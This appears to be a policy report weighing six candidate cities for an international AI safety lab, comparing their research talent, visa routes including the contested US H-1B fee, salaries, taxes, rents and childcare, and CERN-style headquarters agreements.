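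Montreal has a strong research base but very few dedicated safety staff. Mila led 46 of the conference safety papers, second only to MATS with 48, although the classification was lenient and sometimes credited Mila for papers that its members had only mentored. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, had about ten technical staff that year. Canada's other researchers are mostly in Toronto, Edmonton and Vancouver, so the national totals overstate how many Montreal has. Bengio is the main attraction for many people, but the research on eminent scientists and their coauthors suggests that a lab elsewhere could collaborate with him almost as well.

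Zurich's main AI research institution is ETH, where Florian Tramèr's group studies attacks on machine-learning models. Google has a large engineering centre in the city, and OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices there. Switzerland's other federal technical university, EPFL, is in Lausanne, a little over two hours away by train. Zurich is a good place to find able machine-learning researchers, but the lab would have to train most of them in safety research itself. One sign of decline is that ETH, like Oxford, has dropped out of Carnegie's ranking of the 30 leading institutions.

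Paris is harder to judge. The city has Mistral AI and a research laboratory that Meta opened in 2015, and Inria and the École normale supérieure train many of the country's computer scientists and mathematicians. But France has the fewest NeurIPS first authors of the six host countries. Its best-known safety groups, CeSIA and SaferAI, work mainly on policy and risk management and had about 19 people between them in 2025. An international lab would immediately become the city's largest employer of technical safety researchers. It would keep staff easily, but people considering a move to Paris would have few other safety jobs there if the lab closed.

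Singapore's two main universities both rose in Carnegie's ranking between 2022 and 2025, the National University of Singapore from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. Nanyang accounts for 75 of Singapore's 165 highly cited safety articles and also hosts the national AI safety institute. Singapore is a city-state, so all of its 6,600 AI authors and inventors are within commuting distance of any site there. The count of safety staff includes no Singaporean organisations, perhaps partly because it is based on a list of groups that describe themselves as working on AI safety, and in Singapore that work goes on mostly inside universities and government.

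### Beijing

Beijing, which isn't a candidate, has the largest concentration of researchers outside the United States. Carnegie found that 41 percent of the leading researchers it tracked in 2025 worked in China and 34 percent in the United States, compared with 27 percent and 46 percent in 2022. Beijing's Peking University and Tsinghua University rank first and second among the institutions where these researchers work. In Paper Copilot's data, the two universities have 1,466 author entries at NeurIPS 2025, compared with 1,044 for the entire United Kingdom.

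Some of this lead consists of students. According to an Economist analysis reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with about 30 percent in the West. But students become experienced researchers within a few years, which, if anything, makes China's future position look stronger.

Beijing has more safety research than Western lists of organisations suggest. Tsinghua has 145 highly cited safety articles in ETO's data, more than any other organisation. China's annual output of safety articles grew by 365 percent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66 percent for the United States. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so the true output is larger. Beijing also has dedicated safety groups, including Concordia AI and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

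Few of these researchers are likely to come to a lab elsewhere. According to Carnegie, 69 percent of researchers who took their first degree in China now work there, up from 57 percent in 2022, and legal limits on hiring Chinese nationals would keep out some of those willing to leave. Brookings' *The Beijing dilemma* recommends that the United States start by collaborating with cities such as London, Paris and Seoul, in countries that share its values, but warns it not to overlook Beijing's influence. A lab could follow that advice through joint papers and visits, without opening an office in China.

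Of the leading researchers in Carnegie's study, 57 percent took their first degree in China, including many who now work in the United States. In any of the six candidate cities, a large share of the lab's best applicants will therefore probably be of Chinese origin. If the host country cannot admit or clear them, the hiring pool will be much smaller than these headcounts.

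## Visa routes for machine-learning researchers in the six host countries

A lab founded under its host's ordinary law has to use the same visa routes as any other employer, though an intergovernmental lab could negotiate an exemption for its staff. Some nationalities face extra security checks. For a researcher from outside Europe whose partner also wants to work, Britain, France and Canada are usually the easiest of the six countries to move to. Singapore grants visas quickly but restricts the partner's right to work, Switzerland has a quota on permits, and the United States has the most uncertain rules.

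The American rules below are as of autumn 2026. Fees, salary thresholds and processing times for the other five countries are from 2025 unless another date is given. Governments often revise these figures, so a lab should check the current ones before it budgets or makes an offer.

### The H-1B and its exemption for research bodies

American employers hire most foreign professionals on the H-1B, a temporary visa for jobs that require a degree. It lasts three years and can normally be renewed once. The annual cap is 65,000, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university, according to *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026), a bulletin from the US immigration agency, USCIS.

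Demand far exceeds the cap, so the government holds a lottery. The law firm Duane Morris (2025) reports that only a third of candidates won a place for the 2026 fiscal year. Since February 2026 the lottery has favoured better-paid jobs. A candidate gets one entry at the lowest of four wage levels and four at the highest, according to the blog MU Visa Advisor. If one entry gave a 20 percent chance, four would give roughly 59 percent. Winners still have to wait, because employers register candidates in March for jobs that start in October.

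A safety lab could probably avoid the H-1B lottery. Universities, non-profit research organisations and governmental research organisations are exempt from the cap and can file at any time of year. According to the immigration law firm Shusterman, rules in force since January 2025 require research to be only a "fundamental activity" of such an organisation. Previously it had to be the main activity. The same rules also count remote and off-site work, which would help a lab whose American staff worked in more than one place.

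American regulations define a governmental research organisation as a federal, state or local body. A lab owned by several countries would therefore not qualify just by being public. Its founders would need to set up an American non-profit or affiliate with a university.

The exemption may change. According to Espinoza Jaen (2026), the White House received a plan from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) on 24 August 2026 that would alter who qualifies. DHS had not released the text, so nobody outside government could tell whether a new research non-profit would gain or lose.

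The Department of Labor has proposed raising the minimum wages that H-1B employers must pay. The department estimates that the increase would average about $14,000 a year per worker. It would also apply to exempt employers such as universities and non-profit research institutions (Brown University, 2026). A lab that competes with AI companies for staff might well pay more than the new minimum already, in which case the change would cost it nothing.

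### The $100,000 payment

President Trump's proclamation *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), signed on 19 September 2025, required employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker abroad. The State Department's notice confirms that it applied to petitions filed from 21 September. Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) puts the usual cost at $2,000 to $5,000 and reports that the $100,000 payment did not apply to renewals or to people already in the United States on student visas.

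Only 85 employers had paid the $100,000 H-1B fee by 15 February 2026, according to a government court filing cited in Best Law Firms' *Court Blocks $100K H-1B Fee*. Most others apparently hired people already in the country, used other visas or went without the hire.

The first major ruling came on 23 December 2025, when a federal judge in Washington rejected a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen. The judge held that the president's power to restrict the entry of foreigners allowed him to require the payment. The plaintiffs appealed within a week.

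Leo Sorokin, a judge in Massachusetts, then reached the opposite conclusion, ruling on 8 June 2026 for 20 states that had sued, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). The ruling was on hold from 12 June, so the government could keep charging the fee for several weeks, according to the University of Michigan's *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026). On 24 July the Court of Appeals for the First Circuit refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal, and four days later USCIS agreed to stop collecting the fee. It warned that if the courts lifted the order, "DHS still plans to collect payment", according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *CA1 Denies Government's Request for Stay on Order Finding $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

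Trump nevertheless renewed the proclamation for another year on 18 September. On 30 September Judge Haywood Gilliam in California became the second judge to block the $100,000 H-1B fee (IANS, *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee*, 2026). The government appealed on 9 October and asked Gilliam to pause the case during the appeal. A hearing on that request is set for 14 January 2027, according to IANS's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (28 October 2026).

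As of that late-October report, the government could not legally collect the payment anywhere in the country. Its lawyers described the Massachusetts order as universal. A new lab would depend on that order, because Gilliam declined to certify a class of employers. His injunction may protect only the people and organisations that sued. Appeals were pending in Boston, Washington and California. If those courts disagree, the Supreme Court will probably have to decide.

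DHS has proposed a separate fee of $103,265, this time through ordinary rulemaking. It would apply only to petitions under the cap, but the 2025 payment had no general exemption for universities and other cap-exempt employers, according to the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service. The return of the 2025 payment is therefore a bigger risk to a non-profit lab than the new fee. If the payment came back and the lab hired 30 people from abroad, it would owe $3 million, compared with $60,000 to $150,000 at the usual rates. Founders who choose the Bay Area should keep enough in reserve to cover the payment.

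### Other American routes

The O-1A is a temporary visa for people of "extraordinary ability" in science and some other fields. It has no cap, no lottery and no $100,000 payment. The employer or an agent has to show that the researcher has won a major international award or meets at least three of eight criteria, which include original contributions of major significance, reviewing other people's work and a high salary. Someone with several well-cited papers who reviews for NeurIPS could have a good case, while a typical new PhD would have a weaker one. The visa lasts up to three years and can be extended, but the holder's spouse cannot work on the dependent visa.

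The EB-1A leads directly to permanent residence (a green card). Researchers can apply without an employer, but they have to meet a higher standard than for the O-1A. The main difficulty is that the United States limits how many green cards go to people born in any one country. In 2025, applicants born in India who reached the front of the EB-1 queue had waited more than three years, and those in the next category down, EB-2, had waited over a decade.

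Many researchers would already be in the United States as students. After graduating, they can usually work for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and those with science and engineering degrees can extend this by two years. This has been the cheapest way for an American employer to hire a new PhD. But in October 2026, DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging $70,000 for the first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. If DHS adopts these fees, they will total $100,000 for a foreign graduate who uses both periods, before any H-1B costs.

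H-1B workers who lose their jobs now have up to 60 days to find a new employer, change status or leave. *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* (De Guzman, 2026) reports another proposal, which would treat some of them as immediately removable. Under that proposal, a foreign researcher whose lab closed would benefit much less than an American colleague from the other employers in the Bay Area.

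### The United Kingdom

Britain's most suitable route is the Global Talent visa. Researchers can apply without a sponsoring employer, but must first get an endorsement. For research, the endorsing bodies are the Royal Society, the Royal Academy of Engineering, the British Academy and the public funding agency UKRI. The visa has no cap and no minimum salary.

Researchers can get the endorsement by accepting a senior research post at an approved institution or by working on a large grant from an approved funder. Those with neither can submit their record for peer review, as either established or potential leaders. A new international lab would not automatically be an approved institution. Its founders should ask the British government for that status before they agree to a London site, because it would spare most recruits the full review.

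The endorsement takes up to eight weeks and the visa about three more for someone applying from abroad. In 2025 the fee was £766, plus a health surcharge of £1,035 for each year of the visa. A couple coming for five years would therefore pay

2 × (£766 + 5 × £1,035) = £11,882

mostly in advance. This is far more than a couple would pay in France or Canada, though the lab could reimburse it. In return, the researcher can change employer without asking the Home Office, and the partner can take almost any job. Researchers can apply to settle permanently after three years. In November 2025 the government proposed doubling the usual qualifying period for settlement from five years to ten, but keeping three years for holders of this visa.

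A researcher who could not get an endorsement might come on a Skilled Worker visa instead. The lab would need a sponsor licence, and the researcher would need permission to move to another employer, but their partner could still work.

### Switzerland and France

A researcher's nationality matters more in Zurich than anywhere else on the list. Citizens of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway can take a job in Switzerland under free-movement agreements. They need only a contract and a permit that is largely a formality.

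Switzerland sets an annual quota for most other foreigners. The 2025 quota was 4,500 residence permits (B permits) and 4,000 short-stay permits. British citizens have had a separate quota since Brexit. The national government gives part of the main quota to the cantons and keeps the rest in reserve. Employers have not used the whole quota in recent years, so a lab hiring a few dozen people a year is unlikely to be refused because permits have run out.

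To hire a researcher from outside the free-movement area, a Swiss employer applies to the canton and normally has to show that it could find nobody suitable in Switzerland or the rest of the area. This is easier for a safety specialist than for a general programmer. The requirement does not apply to graduates of Swiss universities whose work is of major scientific or economic interest, so a lab in Zurich could hire ETH's foreign doctoral students fairly easily. The partner of a B permit holder can work. Permanent residence usually takes ten years, or five for people who are well integrated and speak the local language.

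France has no quota for researchers and does not require employers to look for a European candidate first. Its Talent permit lasts up to four years. The version for researchers requires at least a master's degree and a hosting agreement with an approved research body. Until the lab had that approval, it could use the version based on the EU Blue Card, which in 2025 required a salary of roughly €59,000. A researcher's partner receives a matching permit with the right to work. Together, the visa and permit cost a little over €300 per person in 2025.

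A researcher in France can apply for long-term residence after five years. Since January 2026, most applicants have needed intermediate French, so a lab that works in English should pay for lessons to reduce the risk of losing staff over the requirement.

### Canada and Singapore

Canada's Global Talent Stream gives employers a faster way to hire foreign specialists. Employers can use it if the job is on a list of occupations that includes software engineers and data scientists, or if a designated partner organisation refers them. The employer pays C$1,000 for each position and promises some benefit to the Canadian labour market, such as training local staff. The government aims to assess the job in ten business days and then process the researcher's work permit in two weeks, though it does not always meet these targets. A highly skilled worker's spouse or partner can generally get an open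 work permit, which allows work for almost any employer.

Getting a work permit takes longer in Montreal than in Toronto or Vancouver because Quebec has its own immigration requirements. The province assesses the job alongside the federal government, and the worker needs a Quebec acceptance certificate. Quebec also selects most of its permanent residents itself and gives considerable weight to French. To qualify for permanent residence through the federal system on the basis of a year's skilled work in Canada, a researcher must intend to live outside Quebec.

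Canada has also tried to recruit H-1B holders directly. In July 2023 it offered them 10,000 open work permits, and applications filled the programme within two days. The federal budget of November 2025 promised a new accelerated pathway. Such a route could greatly benefit a Montreal lab, but only if it opened at the right time and accepted people bound for Quebec, so the founders should not base their hiring plan on it.

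In Singapore most foreign professionals have an Employment Pass. The employer applies, usually after advertising the job locally for 14 days, and most decisions take about ten business days. In 2025 the minimum salary was S$5,600 a month, rising with age. Candidates also need enough points, which are based on their pay, their qualifications and the mix of nationalities at the employer, with extra points for shortage occupations such as AI scientist. A well-paid machine-learning researcher should qualify easily.

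The main difficulty in Singapore is a partner's right to work. An Employment Pass holder earning at least S$6,000 a month can bring a spouse, but since 2021 most spouses have needed their own work pass to take a job. The Overseas Networks and Expertise Pass lets a spouse work with a letter of consent. It also lasts five years and does not tie the holder to one employer, but it normally requires a salary of S$30,000 a month. People with outstanding achievements in research can qualify without that salary, which might suit the lab's director but not most of its recruits. The government grants permanent residence at its discretion, and no fixed number of years guarantees it.

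The following table compares the main routes. American entries are for a lab that qualifies for the research exemption.

| Country and route | Who applies | Cap | Main government fees | Usual time | Partner's right to work | Permanent residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, H-1B | Employer | None for exempt bodies | $2,000–5,000; $100,000 payment blocked | 15 business days with paid fast processing, plus visa interview | Only once a green card petition is approved, in most cases | Separate application |
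| United States, O-1A | Employer or agent | None | About $500 for a non-profit, plus nearly $3,000 for fast processing | As for H-1B | No | Separate application |
| United States, EB-1A | Researcher | Annual limit, with limits by country of birth | About $1,000 for the petition | Over three years for Indians | Yes, on arrival | Immediate |
| United Kingdom, Global Talent | Researcher, with endorsement | None | £766, plus £1,035 a year | Up to 11 weeks | Yes | Three years |
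| Switzerland, B permit | Employer | 4,500 a year for most non-Europeans | A few hundred francs | Two to three months | Yes | Ten years, sometimes five |
| France, Talent | Researcher, with contract or hosting agreement | None | A little over €300 | A few weeks | Yes | Five years |
| Canada, Global Talent Stream | Employer, then researcher | None | C$1,000 for employer, about C$240 for researcher | About a month, longer in Quebec | Yes, in most skilled jobs | Quebec selects its own |
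| Singapore, Employment Pass | Employer | None | About S$330 | About a month, including advertising | Needs own work pass | At the government's discretion |

### One researcher and six offers

Suppose that a lab wants to hire a machine-learning researcher, an Indian citizen who lives in Bengaluru and has just finished a PhD at an Indian university. The researcher has three good conference papers but no major prize, and is married to an accountant who plans to keep working. The lab already has the licences and approvals an employer needs, and the job starts in three months.

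In France, the couple should arrive in time, and both can legally work. If the lab is an approved research body, it signs a hosting agreement and the researcher applies for the visa within days. The accountant will need to find an employer who accepts limited French.

London is possible if the researcher applies immediately. Endorsement for the Global Talent visa takes eight weeks and the visa itself takes three, which leaves two weeks to spare. The main risk is the endorsement, since three papers might not persuade reviewers who judge the record alone. A suitable post at an approved lab would greatly reduce that risk, and the Skilled Worker visa is a reasonable fallback. The accountant can work under either visa.

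A Montreal lab could also meet the deadline if Quebec's part of the process takes no more than a few weeks. The accountant gets an open work permit. Both should start learning French if they hope to stay.

Zurich's rules are stricter. The canton has to accept that no European could do the job, the national authorities have to approve the permit, and the consulate then has to issue a visa. This takes two to three months if nobody asks for more documents. For a March start, the lab would at least be applying near the beginning of a new annual quota. The accountant can work on arrival.

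Singapore would admit the researcher soonest, with about two months to spare. But the accountant would have to find a job there and qualify for a separate pass, so the couple might reasonably turn the offer down.

In the Bay Area, the lab would file an exempt H-1B petition and pay for fast processing. It could have an approval in about five weeks, leaving eight weeks for the visa interview. That may not be enough, because American consulates in India postponed many H-1B interviews by several months in December 2025, after the government began checking applicants' social media. The lab would also owe $100,000 if the court orders were no longer in force when it filed. The accountant could not work at first, and probably not until the government had approved a petition for the researcher's green card. The couple would then join a queue that is years long for Indians.

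Some of these answers would change if the researcher had studied elsewhere. With a PhD from Stanford, the researcher could start work in California under OPT, perhaps before the three months were up, and the $100,000 payment would not apply under the rules as they stood in 2025. A British PhD would let the researcher work in the UK for three years without an endorsement or a sponsor, and an ETH graduate would not have to compete with European candidates for a job in Switzerland.

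A German researcher or accountant could start work in Paris or Zurich without a visa as soon as the contract was signed, but would need one in London, Montreal, Singapore or San Francisco. The researchers most likely to move to a European lab are Europeans working abroad, so Zurich's quota is a smaller handicap than it first appears. Most of these researchers now need a visa to work in London.

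## What a researcher costs, and keeps, in each city

A lab that offers a researcher £110,000 in Paris will spend about £160,000, and the researcher will have about £68,000 after tax. In Singapore the same offer costs the lab little more than £110,000, and the researcher has about £99,000 after tax. People who call a city expensive may mean that it costs employers a lot or that it is hard to live in, and founders need to know both:

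cost to the lab = gross salary + employer's social charges + pension and insurance + office space

left for the researcher = gross salary − income tax − employee's social charges − rent − childcare

Social charges are compulsory payments for benefits such as state pensions and health care. OECD (2026) counts them, along with income tax, in the tax wedge. This is the share of an employer's total cost for a worker that goes to taxes on labour, after subtracting cash benefits to families. In 2025, the wedge for a single person on the average wage was 47.2 percent in France and averaged 35.1 percent across the OECD, according to Emerging Europe's *Driving a wedge* (2026). Senior researchers earn well above the average wage, so their taxes need a separate calculation.

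Office space matters less than salaries. At £700 per square metre, giving each person 12 square metres costs £8,400 a year. A guarded building for secret model weights would cost more, whichever city the lab chose.

### What public and private employers pay

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the closest existing model for a public lab's pay. In September 2026 an advertisement for the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* gave five levels of salary, from £65,000–£75,000 at Level 3 to £145,000 at Level 7. Each salary combines a base with a "technical allowance", which at the top level is almost half of the total. AISI also pays 28.97 percent of the base, but not of the allowance, into the employee's pension. Employers in Britain pay national insurance of 15 percent on earnings above £5,000, according to the payroll company TopSource Worldwide. A Level 5 researcher on £110,000 therefore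 costs AISI

£110,000 + 0.15 × £105,000 + 0.2897 × £61,620 = £143,601

before office space.

These salaries are high for the British public sector but low compared with what AI companies pay. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a two-year post in London. In 2025 Anthropic commonly advertised research posts in San Francisco at around $315,000 to $560,000, not counting shares, and pay has probably risen since. AI companies' London salaries are harder to establish because British employers, unlike Californian ones, don't have to publish a pay range. Senior researchers at Google DeepMind and the American companies' London offices probably earn well over AISI's maximum.

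AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a proposal by the German industry association Bitkom for a similar institute in Germany, puts AISI's total staff at over 250. The budget is about to grow, since HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October, as a single sum rather than a yearly one. Separately from its budget, AISI lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of government computing. An international lab without such an arrangement would have to pay for computing itself.

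### Rent

*Mapping the World's Prices* (Reid and Pozdnyakova, 2025) has the best comparison of rents in all six cities. This Deutsche Bank survey relies mostly on prices submitted by the public. A three-bedroom flat in the city centre cost $6,216 a month in Singapore, $5,560 in London, $5,424 in San Francisco, $4,955 in Zurich, $3,592 in Paris and $2,057 in Montreal.

The order of the most expensive cities varies by year and by survey. Plus Relocation's *What the 2026 "Mapping the World's Prices" Report Means for Global Mobility* (2026) reports that rents in the 2026 edition had risen to $6,285 in Zurich and $6,071 in San Francisco, overtaking Singapore. EuroCost International's *Expat rent prices* (2026), which covers better flats in areas popular with foreigners, ranks London above Singapore, Zurich and San Francisco. Both surveys place Paris below those four, and Montreal's rents are too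 low to put it among EuroCost's ten most expensive cities in the Americas. A family would pay much less rent in Paris or Montreal, but rent is not a good basis for choosing between the other four.

### Tax and childcare

Britain withdraws the tax-free allowance from people who earn over £100,000, which creates an effective income tax rate of 60 percent between £100,000 and £125,140, according to *Tax. Stats* by the law firm Travers Smith. AISI's Level 5 salaries all fall in this range. If a researcher's salary rises from £105,000 to £115,000, AISI pays £11,500 more, including national insurance, and the researcher takes home £3,800 more.

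Under France's impatriate regime, as it stood in 2025, people whom French employers recruit from abroad can exempt 30 percent of their pay from income tax until the end of the eighth year after they arrive. They must not have been tax residents of France in the previous five years, but they can be French. This would help a Paris lab bring Europeans home, though some may reconsider staying when the exemption ends. Quebec used to offer foreign researchers a five-year holiday from provincial income tax, but its 2025 budget abolished this for new arrivals. A lab founded by treaty might be able to exempt its staff from national income tax.

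At the average wage, a married couple with one earner and two children has less than half the income tax burden of a single person in Switzerland and the United States, but the same burden in the United Kingdom, according to the OECD's *Effective tax rates on labour income in 2025*. Even at a senior salary, where the proportional saving is smaller, London compares worse for these families than for single researchers.

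Childcare can cost almost as much as rent. Without a subsidy, a full-time nursery place for a baby easily costs more than £20,000 a year in London, Zurich or the Bay Area. England funds up to 30 hours a week for working parents, but not if either earns over £100,000, and most parents on work visas do not qualify anyway. Quebec's subsidised nurseries charge less than C$10 a day and accept the children of foreign workers, though many have waiting lists. In Paris, public nurseries charge according to income, and school is free from the age of three.

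### One salary in six cities

The table's estimates, in pounds, assume that a lab pays a single taxpayer £110,000 in every city. They use the 2025 rents and mid-2025 exchange rates (£1 = $1.35). The lab's cost includes the employer's social charges and, in San Francisco, about £15,000 for a family's health insurance, which American employers usually provide. It excludes office space and voluntary pensions.

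| City | Cost to the lab | Salary after tax and social charges | Yearly rent, three bedrooms | Left after that rent | Left after renting one bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | 119,000 | 67,000 | 18,000 | 49,000 | 57,000 |
| Singapore | 110,000 | 99,000 | 55,000 | 44,000 | 71,000 |
| Paris, impatriate regime | 160,000 | 76,000 | 32,000 | 44,000 | 62,000 |
| Zurich | 123,000 | 82,000 | 44,000 | 38,000 | 58,000 |
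| Paris, ordinary tax | 160,000 | 68,000 | 32,000 | 36,000 | 53,000 |
| San Francisco | 133,000 | 75,000 | 48,000 | 27,000 | 45,000 |
| London | 126,000 | 72,000 | 49,000 | 23,000 | 46,000 |

Singapore is best for a single researcher, and Montreal for one who needs a family flat. Paris does better than its reputation for high taxes suggests, at least for the researcher. The French state takes a lot from the employer, but some of that pays for a pension and unemployment insurance. Singapore's figures are good partly because neither foreigners nor their employers pay into the state pension scheme. Zurich residents have to buy their own health insurance, which costs an adult about £4,500 a year.

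A London family with one salary and a baby in nursery would have almost nothing left for food. Most such families would need a second income or a cheaper flat further out. Their finances therefore also depend on the partner's right to work, which Britain grants and Singapore restricts. At the 2026 rents, the amount left after renting a family flat would fall to £26,000 in Zurich and £21,000 in San Francisco.

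### How many researchers £66 million would employ

A lab that paid the same salary in all six cities would struggle to hire in San Francisco. Comparable figures for AI researchers' pay in each city are lacking, but general salaries give a rough guide. After tax, a London researcher on £110,000 takes home about twice the average that Reid and Pozdnyakova report for the city. The next table shows what the lab would have to pay elsewhere for researchers to take home the same multiple of the local average. It adds £10,000 per researcher for office space and equipment, and assumes that the whole £66 million goes on researchers.

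| City | Gross salary | Cost per researcher | Researchers for £66 million | Left after tax and a three-bedroom flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | £84,000 | £94,000 | 702 | £22,000 |
| Montreal | £80,000 | £97,000 | 680 | £34,000 |
| London | £110,000 | £136,000 | 485 | £23,000 |
| Paris | £106,000 | £164,000 | 402 | £34,000 |
| San Francisco | £204,000 | £240,000 | 275 | £81,000 |
| Zurich | £208,000 | £240,000 | 275 | £98,000 |

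Researchers would keep the most in Zurich and San Francisco, but the lab could afford the fewest people there. Bloomberg's *Zurich Ranks Top in Disposable Income Poll Despite $7 Coffees* (2026) reports the same pattern in the newer survey, in which a two-earner household has more left after rent in Zurich than in San Francisco. Zurich's average includes many bankers, so a public lab there could probably pay less than £208,000. In San Francisco it might have to pay more than the table's £204,000, which is about $275,000 and well below the bottom of Anthropic's 2025 pay range. At the middle of that range, £66 million would pay for about 180 people.

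These headcounts are all too high for a real institution. AISI has the same budget but far fewer technical staff, because it also pays for policy and operations teams and funds research elsewhere. A lab that spent half its money on researchers could employ half as many as the table shows.

### Would good researchers move for savings?

On the same budget, a lab in Montreal could employ about 40 percent more researchers than one in London, and more than twice as many as one in San Francisco. A researcher's family would also have more left after rent in Montreal than in London. This is a strong argument for a cheaper city if the lab plans to hire machine-learning researchers and train them in safety itself, because there are thousands of such researchers and many already live in cheaper places.

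The case for a cheaper city is weaker for experienced safety researchers, who are few and mostly live in the Bay Area or London. Someone who earns $400,000 in San Francisco is unlikely to take a large pay cut because flats in Montreal are cheap. A low local salary also saves the lab nothing if the lab cannot fill the post at that salary.

AISI's record complicates both arguments. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of whom presumably took a large pay cut to work in one of the world's most expensive cities. Bitkom concludes that top researchers care most about an institute's mission, agility and technical excellence, though it still wants the German institute to be free to pay above public scales. But AISI's record shows only that some good people will accept less money. It doesn't show how many refused, and many of those who came may already have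 lived in London.

A lab in a cheap city could afford to hire a few leading researchers at much higher salaries. Paying 20 of them £300,000 each in Montreal, instead of £80,000, would cost an extra £4.4 million before social charges, or about 7 percent of the budget. Colleagues earning about a quarter as much might resent this, and the higher pay wouldn't attract people who refuse to leave their friends or disrupt a partner's career.

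A cheap city also saves less than you might expect from the headcounts. If 250 staff cost an average of £120,000, they account for £30 million of a £66 million budget. Moving them from London to Montreal, where a researcher costs 29 percent less according to the table, would save about £8.6 million a year, or 13 percent of the whole budget. The 20 expensive recruits would use up half of that saving. A lab that bought its own computing power would spend a smaller share of its budget on staff, so the choice of city would affect its total costs less.

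Some of the saving is possible without moving the lab. AISI lets some staff work from government offices in cities such as Birmingham and Edinburgh. In the 2025 survey, a family flat in Birmingham cost $2,306 a month, so a family there would pay about £29,000 a year less in rent than in central London. On a salary of £110,000, this saving would more than double what the family had left.

Whatever the city, the founders need to be free to set salaries at the lab. German law normally stops federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites the payroll platform Rise's finding that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists has risen 45 percent since 2023, and suggests setting up the German institute as a state-owned company exempt from the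 rule. An international lab could face similar limits if it adopted the host's public pay scales, so its founders should settle how pay will be set before they agree on a site.

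## Headquarters agreements: the legal status a host state can grant

A headquarters agreement is a treaty or contract that fixes an institution's legal status in its host country. It can exempt a lab from many of the visa rules, taxes and pay scales that apply to ordinary employers. CERN has had such an agreement with Switzerland since 1955. The exemptions also make the lab harder to sue. Most of the six host countries grant these exemptions only to bodies that states have founded together.

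### What CERN's agreement contains

The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955) has 31 short articles. The first recognises CERN's legal personality, so CERN can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name.

CERN's premises and archives are inviolable, so Swiss officials may not enter the site without the director-general's consent, and they may not search or seize any document CERN owns or holds. Nobody can sue CERN in a Swiss court unless its council of member states waives its immunity. Switzerland later gave slightly narrower immunity to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Under the fund's 2004 agreement, people can sue it for damage its vehicles cause in Switzerland, and anyone it sues can bring a related counterclaim.

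CERN pays no tax on the buildings it owns and uses, and its foreign staff pay no Swiss tax on their salaries. It is also exempt from compulsory social insurance, though it has to protect its staff in other ways. An ordinary Zurich employer spends about £123,000 on a researcher who takes home £82,000. With the same budget, an exempt lab could pay that researcher £82,000 and have £41,000 left for a pension and insurance. Swiss citizens on staff would normally pay tax unless the lab ran its own internal tax system.

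Switzerland has to help anyone CERN appoints, whatever their nationality, to enter and stay in the country. Swiss immigration limits don't apply to CERN's foreign staff or their dependants.

The agreement also requires CERN to provide a satisfactory way to settle private disputes, since the courts cannot. If CERN and Switzerland disagree about the agreement itself, each names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. Immunity exists to protect CERN's independence, not to benefit its staff personally, so the director-general must waive an employee's immunity when it obstructs justice and CERN can give it up without harm.

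### How CERN's staff get their permits

A foreign employee of CERN gets a legitimation card from the Swiss foreign ministry instead of a work permit. The card serves as a residence permit, according to the Swiss Mission in Geneva's *Guidelines regarding the issuance of legitimation cards* (2015). Spouses, unmarried partners whom the organisation recognises, and unmarried children under 25 can also get cards. CERN's *FAQ Swiss and French cards* puts the usual wait at three to four weeks.

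Family members who want to work can exchange their card for a "Ci" permit, which has been available to CERN families since 1996. The Swiss Host State Ordinance, as reproduced by droit-bilingue.ch, exempts them from the quota on foreign workers and from the rule that employers must prefer local candidates. An Indian researcher who joined a Zurich lab on these terms would not have to wait while the canton checked for suitable Europeans, and an accountant married to that researcher could look for a job almost as freely as a Swiss resident.

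Under the Swiss guidelines, consultants, interns and other non-staff members cannot bring their families, so a lab that relied on visiting fellows would do better to hire them as temporary employees. Staff who leave can keep their status for up to two months, according to CAGI, a welcome centre for international staff in Geneva. H-1B workers in the United States now have about the same amount of time. To stay longer in Switzerland, former staff need a job at another international organisation or an ordinary permit.

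CERN extended its site into France under three agreements dated 13 September 1965. According to Google Arts & Culture, these were a lease, an agreement between the French and Swiss governments, and an agreement on CERN's legal status in France. Visiting researchers who spend most of their time at CERN on long contracts need permits from both countries, according to CERN's *What you need to know about Swiss and French cards*. The French card takes eight to twelve weeks. A lab with branches in two countries would have similar permit problems with staff who regularly worked in both.

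### Why the legal form comes first

Founders have to choose the lab's legal form before they negotiate with a host, because the form determines what the host can offer.

An intergovernmental organisation has the strongest legal position because its member states can write its privileges into the founding treaty or a protocol, which binds all of them, not just the host. Companies and charities cannot normally be members, but they can contribute people and money.

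The alternative is a private foundation with a special agreement. Switzerland gave this status to the Global Fund and Gavi, a partnership that supplies vaccines to poorer countries. The Global Fund's board includes companies, charities and affected communities as well as governments, so a similar board would suit founders who wanted AI companies involved. Under the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007), such an "international institution" must have a structure like that of an intergovernmental organisation and do work of a governmental kind. It also needs international recognition, for instance in a treaty or a policy document adopted by a group of states. A text like the Paris Declaration might be enough if it named the lab.

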